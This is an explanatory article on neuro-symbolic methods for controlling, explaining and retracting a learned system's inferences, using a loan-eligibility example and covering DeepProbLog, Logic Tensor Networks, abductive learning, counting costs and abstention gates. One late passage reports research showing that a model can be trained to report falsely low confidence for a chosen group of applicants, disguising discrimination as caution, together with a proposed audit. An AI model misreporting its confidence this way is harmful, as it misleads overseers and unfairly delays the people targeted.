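# Controlling, explaining and retracting the inferences of learned systems with explicit rules

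## What it means to control a learned system's inferences

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. Many such systems today are neural networks, and lenders, hospitals and security teams use them to conclude that a borrower will repay, that a scan shows a tumour, or that a login is an attack. *Inference* here means drawing such a conclusion from an input, though engineers also use the word for merely running a trained model. Controlling a system's inferences means deciding which conclusions it may draw and on what grounds, and being able to retract a conclusion when those grounds fail. A neural network on its own offers few ways to do this, and many of the methods that offer more combine the network with explicit rules. In the resulting *hybrid system*, also called neuro-symbolic, learned components and symbolic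 rules both take part in training or inference.

### Two ways to reach a conclusion

A lender might use a neural network to decide whether an applicant is eligible for a loan. The network receives the application file as a list of numbers. Each node in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Later layers repeat this process until a final node outputs a number between 0 and 1, the score for "eligible". A training program sets the weights by running the network on thousands of past files with known outcomes, measuring the error in each score and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. *Run time* is the period after training, when the lender uses the system on new applicants.

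A *rule base* holds explicit facts and if-then rules. Its vocabulary consists of *symbols*, named items with a stated meaning that rules can refer to, such as "prior default". Three rules are enough for this lender:

- if the court record shows a default, there is a prior default;
- if the credit file shows a default, there is a prior default;
- if income is stable and there is no prior default, the applicant is eligible.

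A *solver* is a program that works out what follows from logical statements, or whether they can all be true together. It starts from the facts of the case and applies the rules that fit. For example, it derives "prior default" from "the court record shows a default", and the third rule then no longer applies.

A loan officer with no training in computing can check and change those two steps. If the lender decides that a credit-file entry alone should not count against anyone, a clerk deletes the second rule and every later decision follows the new policy. If the court record turns out to belong to someone else with the same name, the clerk withdraws that fact, and the conclusion "prior default" is removed too unless the credit file independently supports it. Removing a fact from a rule base, along with the conclusions that no longer have support, is called *retraction*.

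Nothing in the network corresponds to the second rule, so there is no line to delete. An engineer can print out every weight, but no weight has a stated meaning. Each weight may affect many applicants' scores, and thousands of past files moved it a little during training. Wagner and Garcez (2024) claim in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* that when someone finds an unwanted property in a network, in general the only way to influence the network is to retrain it until a better one turns up, and that retraining commonly makes a network forget things it had learned. They allow for a few exceptions and make the point in passing, so it is safer to read it as a description of usual practice in 2024 than as a law about networks.

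The rule base is clear, but it cannot infer "income stable" from a photographed payslip. The standard complaints about purely symbolic systems, according to Scientific American, are that they handle messy concepts such as human language badly and need vast collections of rules that are hard to build and slow to search. Early expert systems, which used only hand-written rules, had these problems. A hybrid uses the network to interpret messy inputs and the rules to apply the policy.

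### The loan example

In a hypothetical hybrid version of the lender's system, the network processes the file and outputs three probabilities instead of an eligibility score: 0.9 for "income stable", 0.2 for "court record shows default" and 0.5 for "credit file shows default". Each quoted statement is a *neural predicate*, a symbol whose probability of being true comes from a neural network. The three rules above then determine eligibility from these probabilities.

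How rules can work on probabilities needs a definition, and the field long had none that everyone accepted. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose one that covers most existing systems. An *interpretation* assigns a value to every symbol. With three symbols that are each either true or false, there are eight interpretations. The network's probabilities give each interpretation a weight, the logic picks out those in which the statement of interest holds, and inference adds up the weights of the ones picked out. (The general definition has an integral in place of the sum, to allow for symbols with continuous values.)

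"Eligible" holds in exactly one of the eight interpretations, the one with a stable income and a default in neither record. Its weight is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

"Prior default" holds in six of the eight, and the weights of those six add up to 0.6. A clean record therefore has weight 0.4, and 0.9 × 0.4 is again 0.36.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the three probabilities are independent. De Smet and De Raedt make the same assumption in their worked example. The assumption would be doubtful for a real lender, since a default that reaches a court may well appear in the credit file too. If every court default also appeared in the credit file, the chance of a clean record would be 0.5 and the chance of eligibility 0.45. If the two records never showed a default for the same person, these figures would be 0.3 and 0.27. The assumption alone can therefore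 change this applicant's result considerably, even if the rules and the network's outputs stay the same.

### Where each control acts

The network maps a case from the file to the three symbols. The rules turn those symbols into a conclusion, which goes to the applicant. The controls a person may want apply at different steps in this process.

A *gate* is a test, placed before or after the model, that decides whether the system may draw or release an inference. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) calls a gate before the model an ante hoc delegator and one after it a post hoc delegator. The ante hoc delegator can work from the input alone, for instance by catching a file unlike any in the training data. The post hoc delegator examines the model's output, typically its confidence. When a case fails either test, the system *abstains*, meaning that it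 gives no conclusion and leaves the case to a loan officer or another system.

Rules that restrict the output can be applied during training or only at the end, when the system produces an output. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the network is penalized for breaking in training but can still break at run time. With a *hard constraint*, the system excludes every output that would break the rule. When the output is an action, such as a robot's movement or the lender's payment order, a run-time component called a *shield* enforces the constraint by blocking or replacing actions that would break a formal safety rule.

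The lender might keep a *fallback*, an explicit rule-based procedure that replaces the network entirely when the network should not be relied on. This could be a checklist that uses only certified documents.

The remaining controls depend on what lies between input and output. The system builds up *provenance*, a record of which inputs and rules a conclusion rests on, while the rules run. A *concept intervention* corrects the symbols just before the rules run. For example, an officer who has the credit file overrides the network's 0.5, and the solver recomputes eligibility. Deletion has to reach further back than any single case, because a past borrower's file may survive as a stored document, as facts in the rule base, and as small shifts in the network's weights. The document can be erased in the ordinary way, and retraction handles the facts. The weights require *unlearning*, which means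 changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on specified data.

A plain network can have several of these controls too. An engineer can put a gate in front of it and a filter behind it, and unlearning is mostly a problem about networks anyway. But a plain network lacks the row of named symbols in the middle, so an officer can't look there to see that the credit file is the main thing holding this applicant back.

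### Kinds of hybrid

Authors in the field most often start from the classification that the computer scientist Henry Kautz published in 2022, which has six types and its own notation.

1. Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic: symbols such as words go into a network and symbols come out, as in machine translation. Ordinary language models fall under this type, so it is barely a hybrid at all.
2. Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. The chess program Stockfish, which pairs a network with a tree of allowable moves, fits here.
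3. Neuro|Symbolic: a network turns raw data into symbols and a symbolic reasoner takes over from there, as in the loan example.
4. Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro: symbolic reasoning produces or labels the data on which a network trains.
5. Neuro_{Symbolic}: the rules serve as a template for the network's own structure.
6. Neuro[Symbolic]: symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network. Kautz knew of no system that fully achieved this, as Scaraggi and colleagues report.

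Later authors disagree about what the fourth and fifth types contain. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, place rules that shape a network's training in the fourth type and networks that must predict within a fixed set of categories or constraints in the fifth. Scaraggi and colleagues count rules in the training penalty as the fifth type. A type number is therefore a poor guide to how a system uses a rule.

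The survey, a resubmitted 2026 manuscript by Mättas and colleagues that is still under review, instead sorts systems by what passes between the two parts. It counts a system as neuro-symbolic only if the system contains symbols with defined operations on them and those operations take a direct part in training or inference. A chatbot that looks up the lending policy and quotes it does not qualify, but one that writes the applicant's case as a formal query, which a solver then runs, does.

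The survey has nine codes, I0 to I8. The table gives six of them, with invented illustrations from the loan example.

| Code | How the parts join | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | A network puts out symbols that a symbolic program uses | The network supplies the three probabilities to the rules |
| I2 | Rules shape the network's training | Training penalises outputs that make "eligible" and "prior default" both likely |
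| I3 | A symbolic program runs or checks what a network proposes | The network proposes "eligible" and a solver checks it against the rules |
| I4 | Rules restrict outputs or actions at run time | A filter blocks any approval where "prior default" holds |
| I6 | A symbolic program calls a network for part of its work | While deriving "prior default", the solver calls the network to process the court record |
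| I8 | People log, audit or revise explicit records by a set procedure | An officer changes a rule and a log keeps the change and the reason |

Of the other three codes, I0 covers tool use on its own, such as document retrieval, which the survey treats as context. I5 covers formal checkers that verify a property under stated assumptions, and I7 covers loops in which the network and the symbolic part exchange proposals and repairs. One system can fall under several codes.

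### Symbols as a shared language

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that people and machines should interact through symbols because the alternatives are worse. People could learn to understand a network's internal representations, but the paper calls this a poor way to design our own future. The two sides could also exchange raw data, such as highlighted image regions, recorded movements or pairs of examples to compare. This works for skills that are hard to put into words, but for a task with explicit rules it puts an intolerable mental load on the person. For example, it would be hard to convey "ignore defaults older than six years" by ranking pairs of loan files. The symbols also have to be ones that people already use, since the abstractions a network forms for its own efficiency need not match anyone's vocabulary.

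Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a machine needs symbols to think. In their design, an opaque model makes the decisions, with a symbolic interface alongside it. In one of their projects, a user asks why the system chose one plan over another. The program samples the opaque model's behaviour, fits a partial symbolic model to the samples using the user's own concepts, and builds an explanation from the symbolic model, with an estimate of how uncertain each piece is.

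Such an answer approximates the decision from outside. In the loan example, the decision is computed through the symbols, so the rules an officer sees are the ones that produced the 0.36. The lender can therefore change the next decision by deleting a rule from its rule base. If the explanation came from a model fitted alongside the network, deleting a line from that model would change only the explanation, unless a further step fed the change back into the network.

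Wagner and Garcez want such a step to use formal logic. For them, named symbols are not enough if the sentences around them are in natural language, which is informal and ambiguous. Their method maps a trained network's outputs and internal concepts onto logical predicates, each with a degree of truth. A user can then query, for instance, whether any two applicants from different groups but with the same risk get the same outcome, and receive a measure of how far the network satisfies that statement. If the result is unsatisfactory, the statement becomes a constraint in a further round of training, and the cycle repeats until the user is content. This makes the request exact and its fulfilment measurable, though Wagner and Garcez concede that writing queries in logic is not easy. The network also still changes only by training, so the user can ask for a behaviour precisely but has less assurance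 of getting it than a rule in the decision path would give.

Scaraggi and colleagues update the idea with a store of shared rules and facts that every person and component can consult. They expect small updates to that store to avoid some of the retraining that a purely neural system needs. They present a conceptual framework with two illustrative uses, so their argument rests on the design. They also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Better communication might improve that result, but having a common vocabulary doesn't prove that it would.

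All three proposals assume that a symbol stands for the same thing in the machine as it does for the person. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is shaky, because the link between a symbol and the data has to approximate the user's understanding of the symbol, and any learned link is "noisy at best". Labels from crowd workers may be enough for everyday words, but a specialised field may need a separate round of examples from the people who use its concepts.

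Suppose the lender's network had learned to give "income stable" a high probability whenever a payslip carries a large employer's letterhead. The 0.9 would enter the rules as before, the solver would make no mistake, and the provenance would look in order, but the officer would take the figure to be about income. Formal logic cannot prevent this because it only fixes how symbols combine. In De Smet and De Raedt's definition, an interpretation assigns each symbol a value, and what the symbol refers to in the world lies outside the calculation. Wagner and Garcez describe this problem as *reasoning shortcuts*, wrong meanings that still yield correct final answers, and they expect repeated questioning by a person to reduce it.

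A vocabulary can also have gaps. The three rules have no symbol for "disputed", so a default that an applicant is contesting in court has to be recorded as either a default or no default. Kambhampati and colleagues want systems to detect such gaps and ask for the missing concept. In their explanation project, when the program finds no explanation in the terms it has, it treats the vocabulary as possibly incomplete. The lender's solver would give no such sign of a gap, because the three rules return a figure for every file.

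## Connecting a neural network to a set of rules

A trained network has to supply the lender's three probabilities. If a clerk had marked "income stable", "court record shows default" and "credit file shows default" in thousands of old files, the lender could train the network on those marks and add the rules afterwards. But most archives hold only the final decision. Researchers have therefore built systems that train the network through the rules, so that a label on the conclusion is enough to adjust the probabilities the network assigns to the symbols.

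### DeepProbLog and weighted model counting

Researchers often compare newer systems of this kind with *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply probabilities that the programmer would type in by hand in ProbLog. A fact whose probability comes from a network is called a neural predicate. To get the probability of "credit file shows default" for an applicant, the program runs the network on that applicant's file and uses the output.

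The probability of a conclusion q is then

P(q) = Σ_{w: q holds in w} ∏_{i true in w} pᵢ × ∏_{j false in w} (1 − pⱼ).

Here w runs over the interpretations, and pᵢ is the network's probability for symbol i. This sum, which the loan example also used, is called *weighted model counting* because logicians call an interpretation that makes a statement true a "model" of it. In that example, the 0.36 for "eligible" was the weight of one model, and the 0.6 for "prior default" was the total weight of six.

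The formula contains only sums and products, so it has a derivative with respect to every pᵢ. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives along with the probability. It attaches a pair of numbers to each fact, the probability and its derivative, and combines the pairs using the sum and product rules of calculus. The result shows how the conclusion's probability would change if the network's output changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back to individual weights, then carries the derivatives through the network to its weights.

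In the loan example, write s for "income stable", c for the court record and k for the credit file. The probability of "eligible" is s(1 − c)(1 − k) = 0.36. If the true label is "eligible", the usual loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02, and it would be zero if the system had given the label probability 1. Its derivatives are

- for the credit file, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2;
- for the court record, 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25;
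- for income, −1/0.9 = −1.11.

Training moves each reading against the sign of its derivative, so both default readings go down and the income reading goes up. Lowering the credit-file reading by 0.01 reduces the loss by about 0.02, more than a change of the same size to either of the other two. The relative difference grows once the network's last step is included. A yes/no output normally passes through a squashing function with slope p(1 − p), and multiplying each derivative by that slope gives 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. These are the differences between the current readings and the values that "eligible" implies, which are 0 for both defaults and 1 for income.

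A refusal is much less informative. "Not eligible" holds in seven of the eight interpretations, with total weight 0.64, and the derivatives for the same applicant become −1.125 for the credit file, −0.70 for the court record and 0.625 for income. Whatever the actual reason for the refusal, training now raises both default readings, especially the credit file's, and lowers the income reading a little. If the applicant had a clean record and had just lost a job, this step makes the network slightly worse at reading credit files. Other applicants' files may correct the error, but the method doesn't guarantee this, and a network can learn wrong meanings that still give right conclusions.

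The calculation assumes that the two default records are independent. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe independence as the modeller's choice in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. DeepProbLog's basic random facts are independent, but its rules can give two symbols a common cause. The lender could add a symbol for an underlying unpaid debt and make both records depend on it, though there would then be more interpretations to count.

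### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve and colleagues tested the method on a task that has since become standard in the field. The inputs are pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum of the two digits, so a pair showing a 3 and a 5 is labelled 8. The program has a neural predicate that assigns each image a probability for each of the ten digits and a rule that adds two digits. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, from (0, 8) to (8, 0). The probability of the label 8 is found by multiplying the probabilities of the two digits in each pair and adding the nine products.

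A network can learn to read digits this way partly because the extreme sums determine both digits. A pair labelled 0 must be two zeros, and a pair labelled 18 must be two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn ones from pairs that sum to 1, and so on for higher digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network trained to classify each pair directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog reached a higher score after a few thousand training steps, while the ordinary network improved much more slowly. A stronger baseline, which processed the two images separately with shared weights, did better than the ordinary network but still worse than DeepProbLog. The researchers then changed a few lines of the program so that it added multi-digit numbers, and tested it on three-digit numbers after training it only on single digits. Accuracy fell somewhat,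 because one misread digit makes the sum wrong, but the system still worked. The ordinary network could not handle the longer inputs.

A sorting task gave a similar result. The program contained bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and the network had to learn only whether to swap them. After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 without error. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system built on the same principle, sorted about 21% of lists of 64 correctly after training on lists of four.

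These are large advantages, but in every case the programmer already knew a correct and complete rule. Unlike addition, lending policy usually has exceptions.

### Logic Tensor Networks

A different design replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a system of this type, in which a network supplies the degree to which a predicate holds and a numerical operator stands for each logical connective. Its examples use a numerically stable version of the product operators:

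| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | a × b |
| a or b | a + b − a × b |
| if a then b | 1 − a + a × b |

For the loan applicant, "prior default" gets 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, its negation 0.4, and "eligible" 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This equals the probability from before only because each symbol occurs once in the calculation. "The credit file shows a default or it does not" is always true in classical logic, and counting gives it probability 1. If "the credit file shows a default" has the value 0.5, the product operators give the whole statement 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. They also give "default and default" 0.25 instead of 0.5. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that fuzzy methods, unlike probabilistic ones, do not keep all the equivalences of classical logic. Two logically equivalent wordings of a lending rule can therefore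 train the network differently.

Other operators fail in different cases. In Łukasiewicz logic, "a or b" is the smaller of 1 and a + b, which fixes the problem in the first example above. But De Smet and De Raedt consider the rule that a person is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. If each condition is half true, Łukasiewicz logic counts the rule as fully satisfied for someone who is entirely happy, whereas Boolean logic requires at least one condition to be definitely true.

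Rules about all applicants need an operator too. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which uses loan applications as its illustration, gives the usual one. If the rule holds to degree uᵢ for applicant i, then "for all" has the value

1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p )^(1/p),

where p sets the strictness. Suppose a rule holds perfectly for 999 applicants and fails completely for one. Classical logic makes the general statement false. With p = 2 the formula gives 0.97, and with p = 10 it gives 0.50. As p grows, the value approaches that of the worst case. Training then adjusts the network to raise the degree of truth of the whole rule base, so at low p a handful of flagrant violations costs very little. (A training penalty called semantic loss serves the same purpose with exact probabilities.)

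The main gain for the user is speed, because the program evaluates each rule once per case instead of adding up interpretations. However, according to *logLTN* (2023), earlier research had found that not every fuzzy operator suits this kind of training. The Łukasiewicz "and", for instance, is the larger of 0 and a + b − 1. With readings of 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 0 and stays 0 under any small change, so the network receives no signal about which way to adjust. *logLTN* proposes operators that work on logarithms to address some of these problems. *sLTN* (2026), another implementation, leaves the choice of operators open, with a settings object that assigns a numerical operator to each connective.

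### Abductive learning

Abduction is reasoning from a conclusion back to facts that would explain it. In abductive learning, a logic program uses it to produce corrected symbols, and the network then trains on those as if a person had labelled them. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The network converts the input into definite symbols.
2. The logic program checks whether those symbols and the rules together yield the known label.
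3. If they do not, it lists every set of symbols that would.
4. It selects the set most consistent with the network's current output, and the network trains on that set.

For example, a new applicant might have readings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 and the label "eligible". Rounding the readings to definite symbols gives a stable income, a clean court record and a default in the credit file. The rules then derive "prior default", which contradicts the label. Only one set of symbols makes an applicant eligible, so the program changes the credit-file symbol to "no default" and gives the network this symbol as the correct answer.

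Another applicant has readings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 and the label "not eligible". The rounded symbols make the applicant eligible, which again contradicts the label, and seven other sets of symbols would fit it. If the program selects by probability, it picks the set that changes only the credit-file symbol, which has a weight of 0.288 out of a total of 0.568 for the seven. The network is then trained on all three symbols in that set as if they were certain, though the chance that the whole set is right is only 0.288/0.568 = 0.51. The chance of a credit-file default alone is 0.4/0.568 = 0.70. DeepProbLog would have spread its update over all seven sets. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* warns that a wrong selection gives the network a wrong label and that later rounds can reinforce the error.

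The first version, in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), searched for corrections by trial and error in an equation-judging task. According to Manhaeve and colleagues, the program blanked out some of the network's outputs, looked for a consistent explanation, and blanked out others if it found none.

### Why the rules need not be differentiable

Training a neural network requires derivatives with respect to its weights, and a hybrid system can get them in several ways without differentiating its rules. A rule such as "no prior default" is either satisfied or not, so it has no derivative. Logic Tensor Networks soften their rules into smooth functions, but Marra and colleagues list as a misconception the common belief that a hybrid must do this before training.

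In weighted model counting, the rules only determine which interpretations enter the sum. Each term is a smooth product of the network's outputs. An ordinary program that returns yes or no for each interpretation would work just as well as a rule base.

Abductive learning avoids the question because it trains the network only on the corrected labels. EM-NeSy, which Marra and colleagues also describe, is similar but uses probabilities instead of definite symbols. For the first applicant, whose credit-file reading is 0.5, the label "not eligible" raises the probability of a credit-file default to 0.5/0.64 = 0.78. The network trains towards 0.78, and the derivative passes only through the network. With exact counting, EM-NeSy produces the same gradient as DeepProbLog.

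Some other methods call a solver several times on slightly altered inputs and estimate a training signal from the differences between its answers. The rule base can keep its original form, which helps with control because a clerk can still read its lines and delete them.

### The cost of counting

Eight interpretations are easy to add up, but thirty yes/no symbols have over a billion interpretations. Weighted model counting is *#P-hard* (read "sharp P hard"). The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where any proposed solution is easy to check. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and nobody has found one. Even deciding whether one solution exists can be very hard, and counting them all is generally harder.

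In the digit task, each additional digit multiplies the number of options by about ten. Van Krieken and colleagues note that six pairs of single digits add up to 13, while 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. With 15-digit numbers, a single query would require going through around 10¹⁵ pairs.

DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. "Prior default" means "court default or credit default". If an applicant's probabilities for these are 0.2 and 0.5, adding them would double-count the case where the applicant has both. The compiler therefore rewrites the statement as "court default, or no court default and a credit default". These alternatives exclude each other, so the program can add their probabilities to get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and the same circuit works for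 every applicant. If the lender deletes a rule, the program has to compile the rules again, but the neural network can stay as it is.

However, compilation can itself take exponential time and memory, and the finished circuit can be exponentially larger than the rules. Current remedies speed up the circuit, replace the exact count with an estimate, or avoid building the circuit.

#### KLay

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) presents a method for evaluating the circuit faster. Programs had typically evaluated circuits one node at a time, often on an ordinary processor, and some researchers had concluded that circuits were too irregular for graphics processors. KLay sorts the nodes into layers by their height in the circuit, so that a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once, and merges duplicate parts. Maene and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders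 of magnitude over previous methods. The rules must still be compiled into a circuit first, so KLay does not help when they are too hard to compile.

#### A-NeSI

Van Krieken and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate the count. Their program generates sets of probabilities, draws an interpretation from each, and runs the rules on it to get the conclusion. This yields unlimited training examples without real data. The second network learns to predict the conclusion from the probabilities, and they then train the image-reading network through it. The method handled sums of 15-digit numbers, while competing systems had stopped at four digits, and they report no loss of accuracy compared with exact counting.

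Any errors the second network makes carry over into the training signal. Someone also has to choose how to invent the probabilities, which the thesis *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls a significant limitation. Because the second network learned from the old rules, changing the policy would mean retraining it. After training, A-NeSI can drop the estimate and apply the actual rules to the most likely symbols. A lender that wanted to use its actual rules to make decisions would need to use that mode.

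#### DPNL

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids compiling by fixing one symbol at a time. After fixing each symbol, the program runs a checking procedure, called an oracle, to test whether the conclusion is already settled. If it is, the program accepts or discards all the remaining interpretations in that branch together. Otherwise it fixes another symbol.

In the loan example, the program starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of "eligible". Applicants with unstable income are ineligible regardless of their records, so the program discards that branch, which has a weight of 0.1, and the upper bound falls to 0.9. Discarding stable income with a court default removes 0.18 and lowers the upper bound to 0.72. Discarding the credit-file default removes another 0.36, and the one remaining interpretation confirms that the probability is 0.36.

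The program can stop at any point and give bounds that are certain to contain the exact value. If the lender approved only applicants above 0.8, the search could stop once the upper bound fell to 0.72, because the decision could no longer change. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so it would not catch misread payslips.

Valentin and colleagues compared the systems on sums of two numbers, training each system on sums of the length shown. The table gives test accuracy, with the average reasoning time per training example in brackets. "Anytime" means the search stopped at a time limit.

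| Method | 2-digit numbers | 4-digit numbers | 8-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% (0.48 s) | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 83.2% (6.1 s) | timed out |
| DPNL, anytime | 91.2% (0.006 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | 72.3% (1.9 s) |
| A-NeSI, with explanations | 89.5% (0.02 s) | 65.8% (0.03 s) | 70.2% (0.03 s) |

The four-digit column understates what A-NeSI can achieve, because Valentin and colleagues trained all methods for a similarly short time. They acknowledge that van Krieken's team reached 92.6% at this length with far more training. At eight digits all methods trained for longer, and only DPNL and A-NeSI finished. The two are hard to rank because DPNL's average is slightly higher, but its standard deviation across runs was 26 percentage points, against 3 for A-NeSI. DPNL also took more than 50 times as long per example.

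The time limit also has to be chosen carefully. In a task that involved judging 4 × 4 Sudoku grids made of digit images, accuracy was 53%, about the same as guessing, with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, and 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. The bounds were valid in both cases, but a network can learn almost nothing from bounds that are too wide.

### How the frameworks compare

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, measured the time and memory that three general-purpose systems used on four small tasks. Besides DeepProbLog, they tested Scallop, which can save time by keeping only the most probable derivations of a conclusion, and DomiKnowS, which treats rules as constraints in an optimisation problem. On single-digit sums, DeepProbLog was slightly the fastest to train, at 5.8 milliseconds per example against 6.5 for Scallop and 37.7 for DomiKnowS. When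 the task was to decide whether an image contained a red shape above a blue circle, Scallop took 13 milliseconds, DomiKnowS 81 and DeepProbLog 755. The fastest framework depends on the task, so a developer can't identify it from the digit benchmark alone.

Those measurements don't include the accuracy Scallop loses by using its shortcut. In Valentin and colleagues' tests, Scallop with the shortcut averaged 82.6% on two-digit sums, against 91% for exact counting, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. In another task, the network read three features of a leaf from a photograph, and a fixed decision tree used them to name one of 11 species. Scallop scored about 77% on this task with or without the shortcut, but the shortcut reduced the running time from 56 minutes to under six.

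The leaf results show why such comparisons should be interpreted cautiously. DPNL scored 80.8% and DeepProbLog 43.3%, although both compute the exact probability, so the gap presumably comes from training settings or implementation. REINFORCE, a general method that treats the decision tree as a black box and learns by trial and error, took less time than DPNL and scored 79.6%, a difference of one or two leaves out of 110 test images. The tree allows only 120 combinations of features, so exact counting may have had little to offer on such a small problem.

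Results on digit sums and coloured shapes are also weak evidence of how well a system would handle lending. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the field's publications from 2017 to 2024 and found that researchers often build toy tasks around the strengths of their own method. They consider such tasks unsuitable for comparing systems.

Marra and colleagues cite protein design as a much larger case, with training data in which several thousand amino acids interact at once. During training, the method replaces the global count with many small calculations, each predicting one part of the protein from the others. It uses an exact solver only at the end, to propose a protein.

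## Deciding when the system may draw an inference

The lender's hybrid system gives the applicant a 0.36 chance of being eligible. "Not eligible" is more likely, but acting on that conclusion would be wrong in more than a third of such cases. A gate can withhold the conclusion because the system is not reliable enough in these cases. It can also block inferences that nobody should draw, however reliable they are. For example, a bank may be able to infer from card payments that a customer is pregnant, but she would probably object even if the inference were correct.

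### Chow's rule

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters met the reliability problem early. Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected loss. This work led to *Chow's rule* for deciding when to abstain. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct conclusion, 1 for an error and d for abstaining. If the most likely class has probability p, announcing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss when d < 1 − p, or equivalently when p < 1 − d.

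For the loan applicant, the likelier class is "not eligible", with p = 0.64. If d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 and the system refers the file to an officer, because refusing has an expected cost of 0.36 and referral costs only 0.3. With this d, the lender approves applicants whose probability of eligibility is above 0.7, refuses those below 0.3 and refers everyone in between. If d were 0.5 or more, it would never refer anyone, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

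The gate's decision depends only on which of the three ranges an applicant falls in. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. DPNL can therefore stop its search early here too.

Whether an officer sees the file depends on the costs and on the assumption that the two default records are independent. If refusing a sound borrower costs the lender only half as much as approving a bad one, the expected cost of refusing this applicant falls to 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, and the system refuses the application automatically. Without the independence assumption, the chance of eligibility could be as low as 0.27. "Not eligible" would then have probability 0.73, and the system would again refuse automatically.

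*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct. It proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy for errors in those estimates.

### Coverage, error and confidence

Few lenders could say what abstaining costs them, but they can test several thresholds on past files. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines the two standard measures: *coverage*, the fraction of cases on which the system commits to a conclusion, and *selective risk*, the average loss on those cases. Suppose a system makes 120 errors on 1,000 files without a gate. With a gate, it answers 700 and gets 35 of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 5%. The other 300 files go to the officers, including 85 that the system would have gotten wrong. Raising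 the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. Researchers call the practice of answering only some cases *selective prediction*.

The gains can be large. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that a simple confidence threshold brought an image classifier's error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, down to 2% at 60% coverage. (An error there meant that the right label was missing from the classifier's top five guesses, which is a lenient test.)

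A score is *calibrated* if cases with a score of 0.8 turn out right about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. If only 65% of the cases scored 0.8 are right, a threshold of 0.7 lets through cases that Chow's rule would have stopped. An engineer can fix this by replacing each score with the success rate observed at that score. But Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, proves that no such correction can repair a bad ranking, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. If the network scores one file at 0.9 and another at 0.8 but is more likely to be right about the second, every threshold that rejects just one of them will reject the wrong one. Improving on that requires a score that orders the cases differently, which Rabanser gets by checking whether the network's prediction settled or kept changing during training.

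An operator can also abuse a gate that holds back low-confidence inferences. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of people while its overall accuracy stays high. A lender could use such a model to leave a whole neighbourhood's applications waiting for an officer and describe the delay as caution. Rabanser proposes auditing the reported confidence so that an outsider can check whether the uncertainty is genuine.

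### Language models as their own gate

A language model can state its confidence in words, so it could in principle apply Chow's rule to itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and an abstention scored zero. On average, answering scores at least as well as abstaining when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold with d = 1/(1 + λ). A model should therefore be 91% sure before it answers when the penalty is 10, and 99% sure when it is 100.

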